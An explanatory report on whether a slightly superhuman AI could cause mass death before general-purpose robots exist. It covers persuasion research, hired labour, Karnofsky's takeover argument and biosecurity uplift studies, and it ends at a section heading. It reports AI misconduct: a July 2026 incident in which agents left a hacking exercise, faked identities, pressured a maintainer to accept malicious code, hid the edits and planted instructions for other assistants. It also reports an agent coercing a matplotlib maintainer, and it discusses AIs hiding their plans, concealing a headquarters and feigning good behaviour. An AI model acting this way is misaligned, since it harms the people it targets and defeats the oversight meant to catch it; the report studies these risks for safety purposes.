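# Could a slightly superhuman AI cause a mass catastrophe before general-purpose robots exist?

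## The question and what its terms mean

People have long discussed the possibility that AI systems might kill or overpower humans on a very large scale. Much of this discussion involves machines far beyond human ability, or armies of robots under a machine's command. The narrower question here is whether AI software could cause a mass catastrophe when it is only somewhat better than the best human experts at work done on a computer, and robots that can do ordinary physical work are still years away.

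The question came up in roughly this form on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. In May 2024, *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (Gloor, 2024) asked readers what they might be overlooking about the coming years of AI development. One commenter predicted, at better than even odds, that the first slightly smarter-than-human AIs would be fairly safe, because they would have no bodies or legal rights and people could simply unplug them. The commenter thought developers could therefore test very capable systems extensively without much worry that the systems would strike back. The commenter also expected at least a few years to pass between software of this kind and the mass manufacture of dexterous, competent robots.

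Another user asked why robotics should be the obstacle when an AI could persuade people to do much of its work. The commenter agreed that AIs would automate a lot of labour, and that some might cause localised disasters if they went wrong while running large projects, but did not accept that they would cause a catastrophe. The commenter argued that an AI might persuade someone to make a virus, but the virus would probably leave survivors, and the AI would still need people to keep its hardware running. If people caught the AI, it would lose any physical contest. After an argument about how long power plants can run unattended, the commenter set that issue aside and challenged others to sketch a plausible story in which these early AIs kill more than 90% of humans before general-purpose robots exist.

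Nobody in the thread supplied the full story. One person replied that an engineered virus could kill most people, though probably not nearly everyone, but declined to explain how because publishing such details is risky. That reason is defensible, but it means outsiders cannot check the claim. A user called O O doubted the whole scenario, arguing that other AIs would be watching for such plots and that a world facing extinction would respond with far more discipline than it showed against Covid-19. The participants also meant different things by "slightly smarter", "safe" and "catastrophic", which explains some of their disagreement.

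### How capable the AI is

"Superintelligence" is too loose a word for this purpose. The AI writer Matthew Barnett has complained that it covers everything from a hypothetical "GPT-8" to a "Jupiter brain", a computer with the processing power of an entire gas giant. Two people arguing over what a superintelligence could do may therefore have very different machines in mind. *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Linch, 2026) gives a firmer definition, AI that is better than the best humans at almost all relevant tasks, which it attributes to the heads of the large AI companies. But Linch also expects such AIs to control robots and other machines, which leaves out the period before general-purpose robots that the LessWrong commenter was asking about.

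Slightly superhuman AI here means AI that is somewhat better than the best human experts at most work done on a computer, can run as many copies at once, and cannot invent technology decades ahead of ours at will. The limit on invention excludes scenarios in which an AI designs microscopic machines that then build whatever it specifies, because such an AI would not need robots. The LessWrong commenter considered sudden nanotechnology a weak argument for early danger, along with two others: that AIs might easily manipulate people on a large scale, and that only weeks or months might separate slightly superhuman AI from something radically smarter. The definition leaves both of these possibilities open, since persuasion is work done on a computer and nobody knows how long AI will stay at this level. If the stage lasts a few weeks, the answer to the question will matter much less than if it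 lasts five years.

"Slightly" describes the ability of one copy of the AI. An organisation with enough computers can run thousands of copies around the clock, each doing the work of a first-rate programmer, virologist or negotiator. Few governments could assemble a workforce that large and skilled. So an AI that is only slightly better than any single expert can still do more expert work than most institutions.

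The advantage will also be uneven. The commenter expected no clear moment when the first such AI arrives, because AI abilities are lopsided by human standards. Another commenter noted that a system slightly above the average person overall would be exceptional at several things. Those strengths matter more than the average when judging danger. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses "superdangerous" to describe a superhuman AI that would seriously threaten humanity if it had goals with catastrophic consequences. The skills that could make an AI superdangerous include strategic reasoning, manipulation, hacking and research on new technologies. Bengio adds that an AI need not beat people at everything, and that mastering language but not robotics might be enough to do great harm.

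In February 2026 Linch judged AI to be better than the best humans at a narrow range of tasks, such as chess and weather forecasting. Linch rated it about level with skilled professionals at programming and competition mathematics, and slightly worse than people at most other things. As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and many copies of a model can work together. These models meet the definition in parts of programming and mathematics, but not yet in most of the work that people do on computers.

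### What counts as a general-purpose robot

General-purpose robots are machines that can do most of the physical jobs people do, in ordinary surroundings, reliably and in large numbers. Drones, driverless cars and factory arms already exist, and an AI could use or misuse them in the scenario considered here, but they do not qualify because each can do only a narrow range of tasks. A welding arm repeats its movements while a conveyor brings it the parts. A driverless taxi can cross a city but cannot change its own tyre. A drone can photograph a broken power line, but somebody still has to climb up and mend it. Linch's examples of what AI still did poorly in early 2026 included folding laundry, driving in snow and skilled manual labour.

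The words "reliably and in large numbers" matter as much as the range of jobs. A good demonstration of a humanoid robot shows that engineers can build one that works under those conditions. A few thousand excellent robots might staff some factories but would be far too few to replace the people who keep a continent's electricity, water and transport running.

A world with slightly superhuman AI and no general-purpose robots may not be coherent. Gloor's post criticises forecasts that follow one trend closely but ignore its effects on everything else, and so predict, for example, hospitals full of Covid patients and restaurants full of diners. Predicting very capable AI alongside the robots of 2026 could be a similar mistake, because companies would surely set the AI to work on robots. One participant in the thread thought an AI that was making decent progress on software could develop better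 robot controls within months or years, with no people around to help. The commenter's gap of "a few years" was a guess too, and the thread contains no evidence for it.

Still, writing better control software is quicker than manufacturing millions of machines, which takes factories and parts. Some gap seems likely, though its length is unknown. It is best to treat the absence of robots as a temporary condition that an AI might itself work to end.

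### How many people die

The challenge on LessWrong set the threshold at 90% of people dead, and the answer depends on the threshold. Percentages can mislead, so it helps to convert them to numbers of people. In a world of 8.3 billion, 90% dead means about 7.5 billion deaths and 830 million survivors.

| Share killed | Deaths | People left alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3 million | 8.29 billion |
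| 10% | 830 million | 7.47 billion |
| 90% | 7.47 billion | 830 million |
| 99% | 8.22 billion | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 8.299 billion | 830,000 |
| 100% | 8.3 billion | none |

A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people. Extinction means the death of every human. Catastrophes short of extinction vary widely in how many people survive. Raising the death toll from 90% to 99.99% of humanity adds about 829 million deaths, nearly as many as the first 10%, but reduces the number of survivors from 830 million to 830,000. Each further nine in the percentage killed (90%, 99%, 99.9%) leaves a tenth as many survivors.

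The number of survivors matters as much as the number of deaths, because survivors may be able to rebuild a country, run a power station or switch off a computer. An attacker who wants everyone dead has to reach the last scattered groups, and a method that works on crowded cities may do nothing to them.

The scheme also needs to include small disasters. The LessWrong commenter explicitly allowed for localised ones, and used "safe" to mean something weaker than being unable to do any large-scale damage. A person could accept the whole prediction and still expect AI to cause some terrible accidents.

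### Death, takeover and whose aims are at work

Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not they kill anyone. An AI might come to control governments by using money and blackmail and by making itself useful, and have no reason to kill the people it governs. Mass death can also happen without a takeover, for example if a terrorist group uses AI to help make a disease that kills hundreds of millions of people.

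In a long reply in the LessWrong thread, one commenter took up the second possibility, arguing that AIs not wildly smarter than humans in any key domain could acquire substantial power without robots, either by escaping from the company that ran them or by working unwatched inside it. The commenter stressed in a footnote that the argument was about power, not large-scale loss of life, but found that plausible too. The argument does not answer the challenge to describe 90% of humanity dying, but it does suggest that a death toll is too narrow a test of whether early AI is safe.

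"Takeover" also needs a strict definition. Barnett objects that people apply the label "power-seeking" to behaviour as harmless as working an honest job for money, and the same objection would apply to a loose use of "takeover". An AI that trades, earns and manages a business under the law has influence, perhaps a lot of it, but it has not taken over as long as people can overrule it both legally and in practice. Bengio uses "catastrophic" more broadly than this report does, to cover severe damage to human rights and democracy as well as deaths. Only some of that damage would amount to takeover.

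The aims behind an attack may belong to a person or to the AI. Bengio distinguishes between someone deliberately instructing an AI to do something catastrophic and someone instructing it in a way that leaves it autonomous and pursuing dangerous goals of its own, such as preserving itself. One LessWrong participant thought the biggest danger from systems at this level was people weaponising them. When a person is behind the attempt, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more able someone is to do a task with AI than without it. The distinction also affects what the attacker needs afterwards. People bent on mass killing may not care whether their AI is still running a year later, but an AI with long-term goals of its own needs its computers to keep running so that it can pursue them.

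Bengio puts the pieces together in a rough formula for the risk:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

P(A) is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. P(B) is the probability that someone then orders such an AI to do something catastrophic, and P(C) is the probability that someone's instructions produce an autonomous AI with dangerous goals. P(D) is the probability that existing defences protect us anyway. The square bracket is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. For example, if P(B) and P(C) were each 10%, the bracket would equal 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The formula treats B and C as independent, which is doubtful, because people careless enough to allow one are probably careless about the other. In that case, the bracket's true value would be somewhat lower.

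Whether AI could cause a mass catastrophe without robots bears mainly on the last factor, 1 − P(D), which is the probability that an attempt succeeds, given that somebody or something is trying. The probability that AI acquires hostile goals belongs to P(C), a separate subject with its own evidence. Linch, for example, argues that developers can shape what these systems want but cannot specify or verify it. Evidence that an AI could do something terrible would not be evidence that it wants to. A question about ability can take hostile goals as given, as the LessWrong writer on power did in reasoning "conditional on these AIs being arbitrarily misaligned", meaning with goals as far from human interests as one likes to assume.

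### Three questions in place of one

The LessWrong commenter gave several distinct reasons for doubt. The challenge about 90% of humanity concerns whether a slightly superhuman AI could do the harm at all. The AI would have to find a method that works through people, existing machines or living organisms, and carry it out despite any defences people and other AIs put up.

The commenter's remark about hardware raises the separate problem of whether the AI could survive the catastrophe. AI runs on human-maintained infrastructure, meaning the power plants, grids, data centres, chip factories, mines and transport that people operate and repair. An AI that killed those people could run only on what they left behind, unless it had become what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, able to keep itself and its industry going with every human dead. The commenter set this problem aside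 to pose the challenge, but it makes the larger death tolls harder to explain as the plan of an AI that wants to survive. It doesn't make them harder to explain as the work of people who don't care what happens to the AI.

Even an AI with hostile goals and a workable method might hold back, because it expects to fail or because it expects to succeed and then shut down when the electricity runs out. The commenter called this "rational self-restraint" and counted on it. Such restraint depends on the AI judging its own position correctly and having something to gain by waiting. An AI that could get people to build robots for it might well prefer to wait, but this would protect people only until the robots were ready.

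## How software can act on the physical world without robots

Software affects the physical world only when a person or a machine acts on its output. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this limit to that of a crime boss in prison, who can still run an empire. It describes how an AI could get people to help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. With internet access, an AI could also do anything that a remote worker or a hacker does from a desk.

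How much an AI can do through software depends on its surroundings. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, describes an advanced AI that could do very little in a small data centre in the Amazon jungle or in seventeenth-century London. Today the same AI could rent computers almost anonymously and deal with people who are used to knowing colleagues only by email and video. The essay assumes that the AI has no exotic technology and no more power over people than the best human con artist. This makes it close to a slightly superhuman AI, except that it thinks a hundred times faster than a person. The essay predicts that such an AI would begin with hacking, bribery and impersonation, and would eventually need some way of giving orders to people.

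### Workers who do not know the purpose

The most ordinary way for an AI to get physical work done is to pay people to handle, inspect and transport things according to its plan and instructions. Warehouse staff already fetch items listed on a screen, and couriers deliver parcels for apps without knowing what is inside. Few of them would notice if an AI started writing their instructions.

Early trials of AI agents using people for physical work were clumsy. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, messaged customers and could ask Andon Labs staff to fill the shelves. It sold some goods below cost, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and lost money. In February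 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents book people for errands and other physical jobs. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, signed up and found that the jobs were mostly publicity for AI start-ups.

In both cases people were willing to work for an AI, and in the shop they did fill the shelves. The shop's problems came from the model's poor business sense, which may well improve in better models. Hiding the purpose of a large project is harder. Small jobs look innocent, so the AI has to split the project into pieces, but somebody must eventually put them together. Workers who don't know the purpose also do worse work. A builder who has only a list of measurements, and doesn't know what a room is for, won't notice that its door is in the wrong place. The AI can't inspect the site itself, so it has to rely on photographs and reports from people who may be careless or lying.

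### Persuasion, deceit and threats

Someone who knows the aim can improvise, but the AI first has to persuade that person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI is in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

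The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached on how to beat it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. An AI that made things up would therefore lose little persuasive power, at least in a short chat with strangers.

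The same team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any share of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had worked for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the professionals raised it by 7. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, that the AI models tested were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

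Everyone in those studies had agreed to have a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people covertly during ordinary use. They built an assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

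Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for basic income by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive attitude scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one. The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, even though the researchers had picked the topic because there were so many ways to bring it up. They then added suggested conversation topics and an economics story to the site, but 40% of the group still never saw the argument.

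These results ease the fear that a chatbot might quietly change what a whole population believes. They are less reassuring about plots, which depend more on a few committed helpers than on public opinion. But none of these experiments asked anyone to break the law or take a serious risk, and giving up part of a £1 windfall is a much smaller step than renting a warehouse under a false name.

An AI could make up for a low success rate by approaching huge numbers of people. If it contacted a million and one in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have a hundred helpers. But the other 999,900 people would also have heard the request, and if one in a hundred of them complained, there would be about 10,000 complaints. The AI could improve this ratio by choosing targets carefully and starting with people who already like it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many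 of them demanded it back, although the model had made no effort to organise them. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* cites this case and another in which an AI, without trying to, caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

An autonomous AI agent has also tried to coerce someone. Anthropic recounts that after a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind. A drawback of blackmail is that it alerts the victim to an enemy, and the victim may go to the police.

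### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 an AI model used several kinds of deception on real people without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately left them access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest came from Claude Mythos 5, which went outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records.

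In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding assistants, run harmful code.

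The maintainer refused. A member of the public who grew suspicious opened the code only inside a sealed-off test environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. The activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody at the institute noticed until 28 July, when a monitor flagged traffic leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff shut everything down within an hour.

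The model may have thought the whole thing was a game, since it had referred to its targets as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulation. They stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its notes on the work so far, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. After 16 such edits, the model still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap between answers and behaviour. These rates are at best a rough guide to real-life behaviour, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation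 may act differently outside one.

The agent attempted only digital harm, but an AI could also try inventing people to vouch for a request to a shipping clerk or a laboratory technician. The defence would again be an employee who thinks the request is odd and checks it with someone else.

### Manufacturers and laboratories for hire

An AI can buy things from professionals instead of teaching amateurs to make them. Contract manufacturers turn emailed drawings into circuit boards, machine parts and finished products, using their own machines, materials and skilled staff. The AI supplies the design, places the order and pays. This avoids many of the quality problems of casual labour, because the manufacturer inspects its own work and has a reputation to protect.

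Some laboratories now work in a similar way. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The model proposed batches of mixtures for making a protein without living cells, the laboratory's machines prepared and tested them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of producing the protein had fallen by 40%. People still had to handle reagents and improve the procedures. The laboratory's owner also cooperated fully, which a hostile AI could not count on.

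Suppliers ask who the customer is and what the product is for, at least when an order looks strange, and they keep records that investigators can read later. Automated equipment can run only the procedures somebody has set up. Somebody at the delivery address then has to sign for the finished goods, unpack them and make them work. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. That seems to assume the AI's designs would work almost at once. A slightly superhuman AI would get things wrong and have to try again, which means more orders, more time and more people who might become curious.

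### Control systems, drones and vehicles

Computers already open valves, run pumps and switch electrical circuits. An AI that broke into such a control system, or was put in charge of it by the owner, could act on the physical world in seconds without human hands. But it could do only what the equipment was built to do, so it could not use a valve's controls to replace the valve. Control systems are therefore far better suited to disruption than to making things, and people on site can often switch to manual control. How much damage an AI could do by attacking computer networks is an open question, but such attacks would not give it a workforce.

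Software can also move vehicles by directing their drivers through a navigation service. Anyone who controlled a popular service could fill a street with traffic or keep drivers away from a place, and it might take hours for anyone to suspect that this was deliberate and not a fault.

Drones, driverless vehicles and remotely operated machines offer more freedom of movement, and an AI could pilot or drive them through teleoperation (controlling a machine from a distance). *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* argues that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. If so, a better AI could do more with the same machines. It also expects that companies might voluntarily put AIs in charge of robot fleets, so an AI would not need to steal them. Someone still has to charge the batteries, load the cargo and repair what breaks, and owners can cut the radio link or stop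 recharging a fleet that misbehaves.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

An AI could combine these channels, having a factory make a part, a courier deliver it and a hired technician fit it. A large population of AIs would help with the extensive planning and correspondence needed to coordinate such work. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI could defeat all of humanity even if it were no smarter than people, because there could be so many copies of it.

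The argument assumes that an AI able to do whatever a person working remotely can do arrives around 2036. Karnofsky assumed that training it takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years. Whoever trained the AI could instead use the same amount to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more cheaply. Karnofsky compared them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

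Karnofsky argued that AIs would try to keep people from unplugging them by setting up an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. Human allies might rent or buy the property in their own names, or the AIs might take over part of a company's data centre and fake evidence that they were doing their normal work. A headquarters could grow until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. The AIs could also spread themselves over several sites. Most of them would behave well until they had a real chance of winning.

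Some of this argument's premises have held up better than others since 2022. The assumption about AI's ability is holding up well. AI has not yet mastered most remote work, but it now does long software tasks with little help, a decade before the date in Karnofsky's example. Companies have also adopted AI widely for ordinary work, as Karnofsky expected. By July 2026, AI coding assistants were so common that Mythos 5 planted instructions meant for other people's assistants to read and obey.

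The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. Since 2024 developers have got better answers by letting models reason at length before they reply, which uses more computing power per task. If a copy needed a hundred times the computing power that Karnofsky assumed, the several hundred million copies would shrink to about 3 million, still more than the number of people in the United States armed forces and reserves. One reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left for running copies. Karnofsky replied that a company with such an AI would soon find the money, and that seems right.

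It is much less certain that AIs would coordinate. The argument assumes they will work together against people, but Karnofsky suggested only that systems built by similar methods might have similar goals. There is now a little evidence about whether they can work together. During the July incident, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. But those agents had all received the same task, which is very different from AIs at rival companies joining a revolt.

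The headquarters remains hypothetical. No AI is publicly known to hold property that people could not take away from it. In July the agents ran unnoticed for days, then lost everything within an hour of being discovered. A more careful group of AIs might do better, especially if people depended on them too much to switch them off. That kind of power would be closer to ruling through human workers who have their own reasons to cooperate than to having a secret base.

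### What money and advice cannot buy

Sceptics argue that even with a trillion dollars and the working capacity of a million people, the copies would struggle to build enough military equipment to defeat humanity. A large factory needs permits almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory would also need a large, skilled workforce, so many employees would be able to work out what they were making, and some would tell the government. A remote island would have no neighbours, but the AI would need to build a port and an airport before it could start on the factory, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops might produce a lot of light weapons between them, but probably not the heavy equipment needed to win a war.

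An AI can give excellent advice and pay people well to follow it, but it cannot make sure that they do. Small chances of failure add up over a long project. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of going right, the whole plan has only a 35% chance of working. At 99% a step, the chance rises to 90%, but that reliability is hard to achieve when the work depends on strangers who do not know its purpose.

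People build enormous things through subcontractors who never meet, and most large companies depend on this. It works because they can rely on contracts, inspectors and courts, and because their managers can visit the site. An AI running an apparently legal business would have many of the same advantages, including the right to sue a supplier, but it would lose them once the project became something no court would protect. Failed steps also matter less when the AI can try again, and an AI with many copies could run several plans at once, as long as one failure did not expose the others.

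The sceptics' reply is therefore strongest against an AI secretly building an army to match the world's armies. It is weaker against a plan that needs only a few people, a short time and equipment already on sale, and it barely applies to a world in which people have voluntarily given AI control of weapons and essential services. Some sceptics accept this and conclude that the sensible precaution is not to give AI such control.

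### How many people can keep a secret

How many people know about a plan has a large effect on whether it stays secret. The physicist David Robert Grimes put numbers on this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), a paper meant to show that conspiracies on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon fall apart. In Grimes's model, the chance that a secret has come out by year t is

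1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of revealing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that everyone keeps the secret for a year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one person reveals it. The model treats that chance as a constant yearly rate of exposure. Grimes's most generous estimate of p was about four in a million.

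With a thousand people in the secret, the bracket comes to about 0.004. With a million people it comes to 0.98.

| Time since the start | Chance of exposure, 1,000 people | Chance of exposure, 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.4% | 62.5% |
| 5 years | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| 10 years | 3.9% | over 99.9% |

For AI, the model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured p for people who work for a machine. It shows why an AI would want workers who know nothing of its plan: N counts only people who understand the plan, so a million unwitting contractors add nothing to it. The formula leaves out the chance that unwitting workers become suspicious, as the software maintainer did in July.

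Commenters on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers, criticised the model because Grimes estimated p only from conspiracies that had come to light. Leaving out the secrets that people have kept would make p too high. They gave the example of Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, whose work stayed secret for far longer than they thought the model allowed. That example alone does not refute the model, since the formula gives a 69% chance of exposure for 10,000 people over thirty years, which leaves a 31% chance that the secret lasts. The missing cases are a more serious problem, because nobody can count the conspiracies that remain undiscovered.

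The formula also covers only leaks from insiders. Outsiders can expose a plot too, for example when a bank queries a payment or a neighbour wonders about the lorries. In July, none of the agents revealed what they were doing, but a monitor exposed them by detecting unusual network traffic.

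## Engineered pandemics

A contagious disease spreads from person to person without further help from whoever released it, whereas someone has to build and deliver every bomb. Most of the physical work therefore comes at the start, and a handful of people might be able to do it. This is why people who imagine a catastrophe without robots most often name a pandemic. Pandemics came up repeatedly in the LessWrong thread, and Yudkowsky and Soares put one in the fictional takeover story in their book.

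Starting an engineered pandemic is hard. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, trained scientists and several years, but its attempts at biological attack caused no known deaths. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, by contrast, had tens of thousands of staff. Much of the risk depends on how far AI could give a small group the capabilities of a state.

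### Five stages

| Stage | What AI could ease | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Finding, explaining and combining research; planning | Little, if the AI is good enough |
| Laboratory work | Advice, analysis, control of some automated equipment | Skilled hands, materials and a working laboratory |
| Release | Planning | Somebody to carry it out, knowingly or not |
| Spread | Little, because the disease does the work | Ordinary human contact |
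| Society's response | Confusing the public, or helping the defenders | Decisions, manufacturing, nursing and cooperation |

AI helps most with the tasks at the top of the table. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviewed the research and concluded that AI does help people, but mainly with digital tasks. The review found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen (a disease-causing organism) and researchers then confirmed in a laboratory that it worked. It also warns against treating novelty as danger, since a genetic sequence unlike anything in nature may be harmless.

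How much AI helps depends on the attacker. A lone attacker gets information and advice but still lacks skill and equipment, while an organised group can divide the work among people with different training. A state programme already has experts, so AI adds proportionally less. But Chan and colleagues point out that even a small improvement may matter more there, because the state also has the laboratories to use it.

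### Beginners in a laboratory

Early studies of AI and biological weapons mostly asked people to write plans. OpenAI and the research institute RAND each compared people using AI with people using only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Those studies used models from around 2023 and involved no laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. They randomly assigned 77 volunteers to have the internet and the leading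 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three central tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

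The trial was too small to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models on beginners, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the chat logs and laboratory notebooks and found a cause for the result other than a lack of hands-on skill. Many people read the result as proof that hands-on skill was the obstacle, and both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that reading. But one of the harder tasks began with a choice of materials and method, which is work done at a computer. The original analysis counted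 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task, so it looked as though most had failed at the lab work.

The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The others had often chosen wrongly because the AI advised them badly. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, their success rate in the lab was 41%, about twice what the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They think a new trial might find more uplift. The 41% may be too high, since people who chose correctly despite bad advice were perhaps more capable to begin with.

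Some of their SecureBio colleagues go further and call hands-on skill an unreliable defence. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) examine know-how that people find hard to write down or teach. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years, but they argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills.

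The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had not expected. But only about one person in twenty finished the central tasks in eight weeks, and the participants were given a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to acquire.

### Tests at a computer

AI makes a much clearer difference in work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered biology questions and wrote code with or without AI. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure, that AI users were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On one long written test in virology, AI made no significant difference.

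Models also beat specialists at some questions about troubleshooting experiments. On the difficult questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialities. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of longer tasks that combine biology with programming, leading AI agents matched or exceeded the human experts, and one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully.

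Having people write attack plans tests the danger more directly, and the evidence is mixed. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people without expert knowledge plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, using either AI or ordinary web searches. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some of the AI's instructions were as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. They tested only Amazon's models, before release, so the results can't show that the stronger models released since are safe.

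### Why Anthropic offers the same model in two forms

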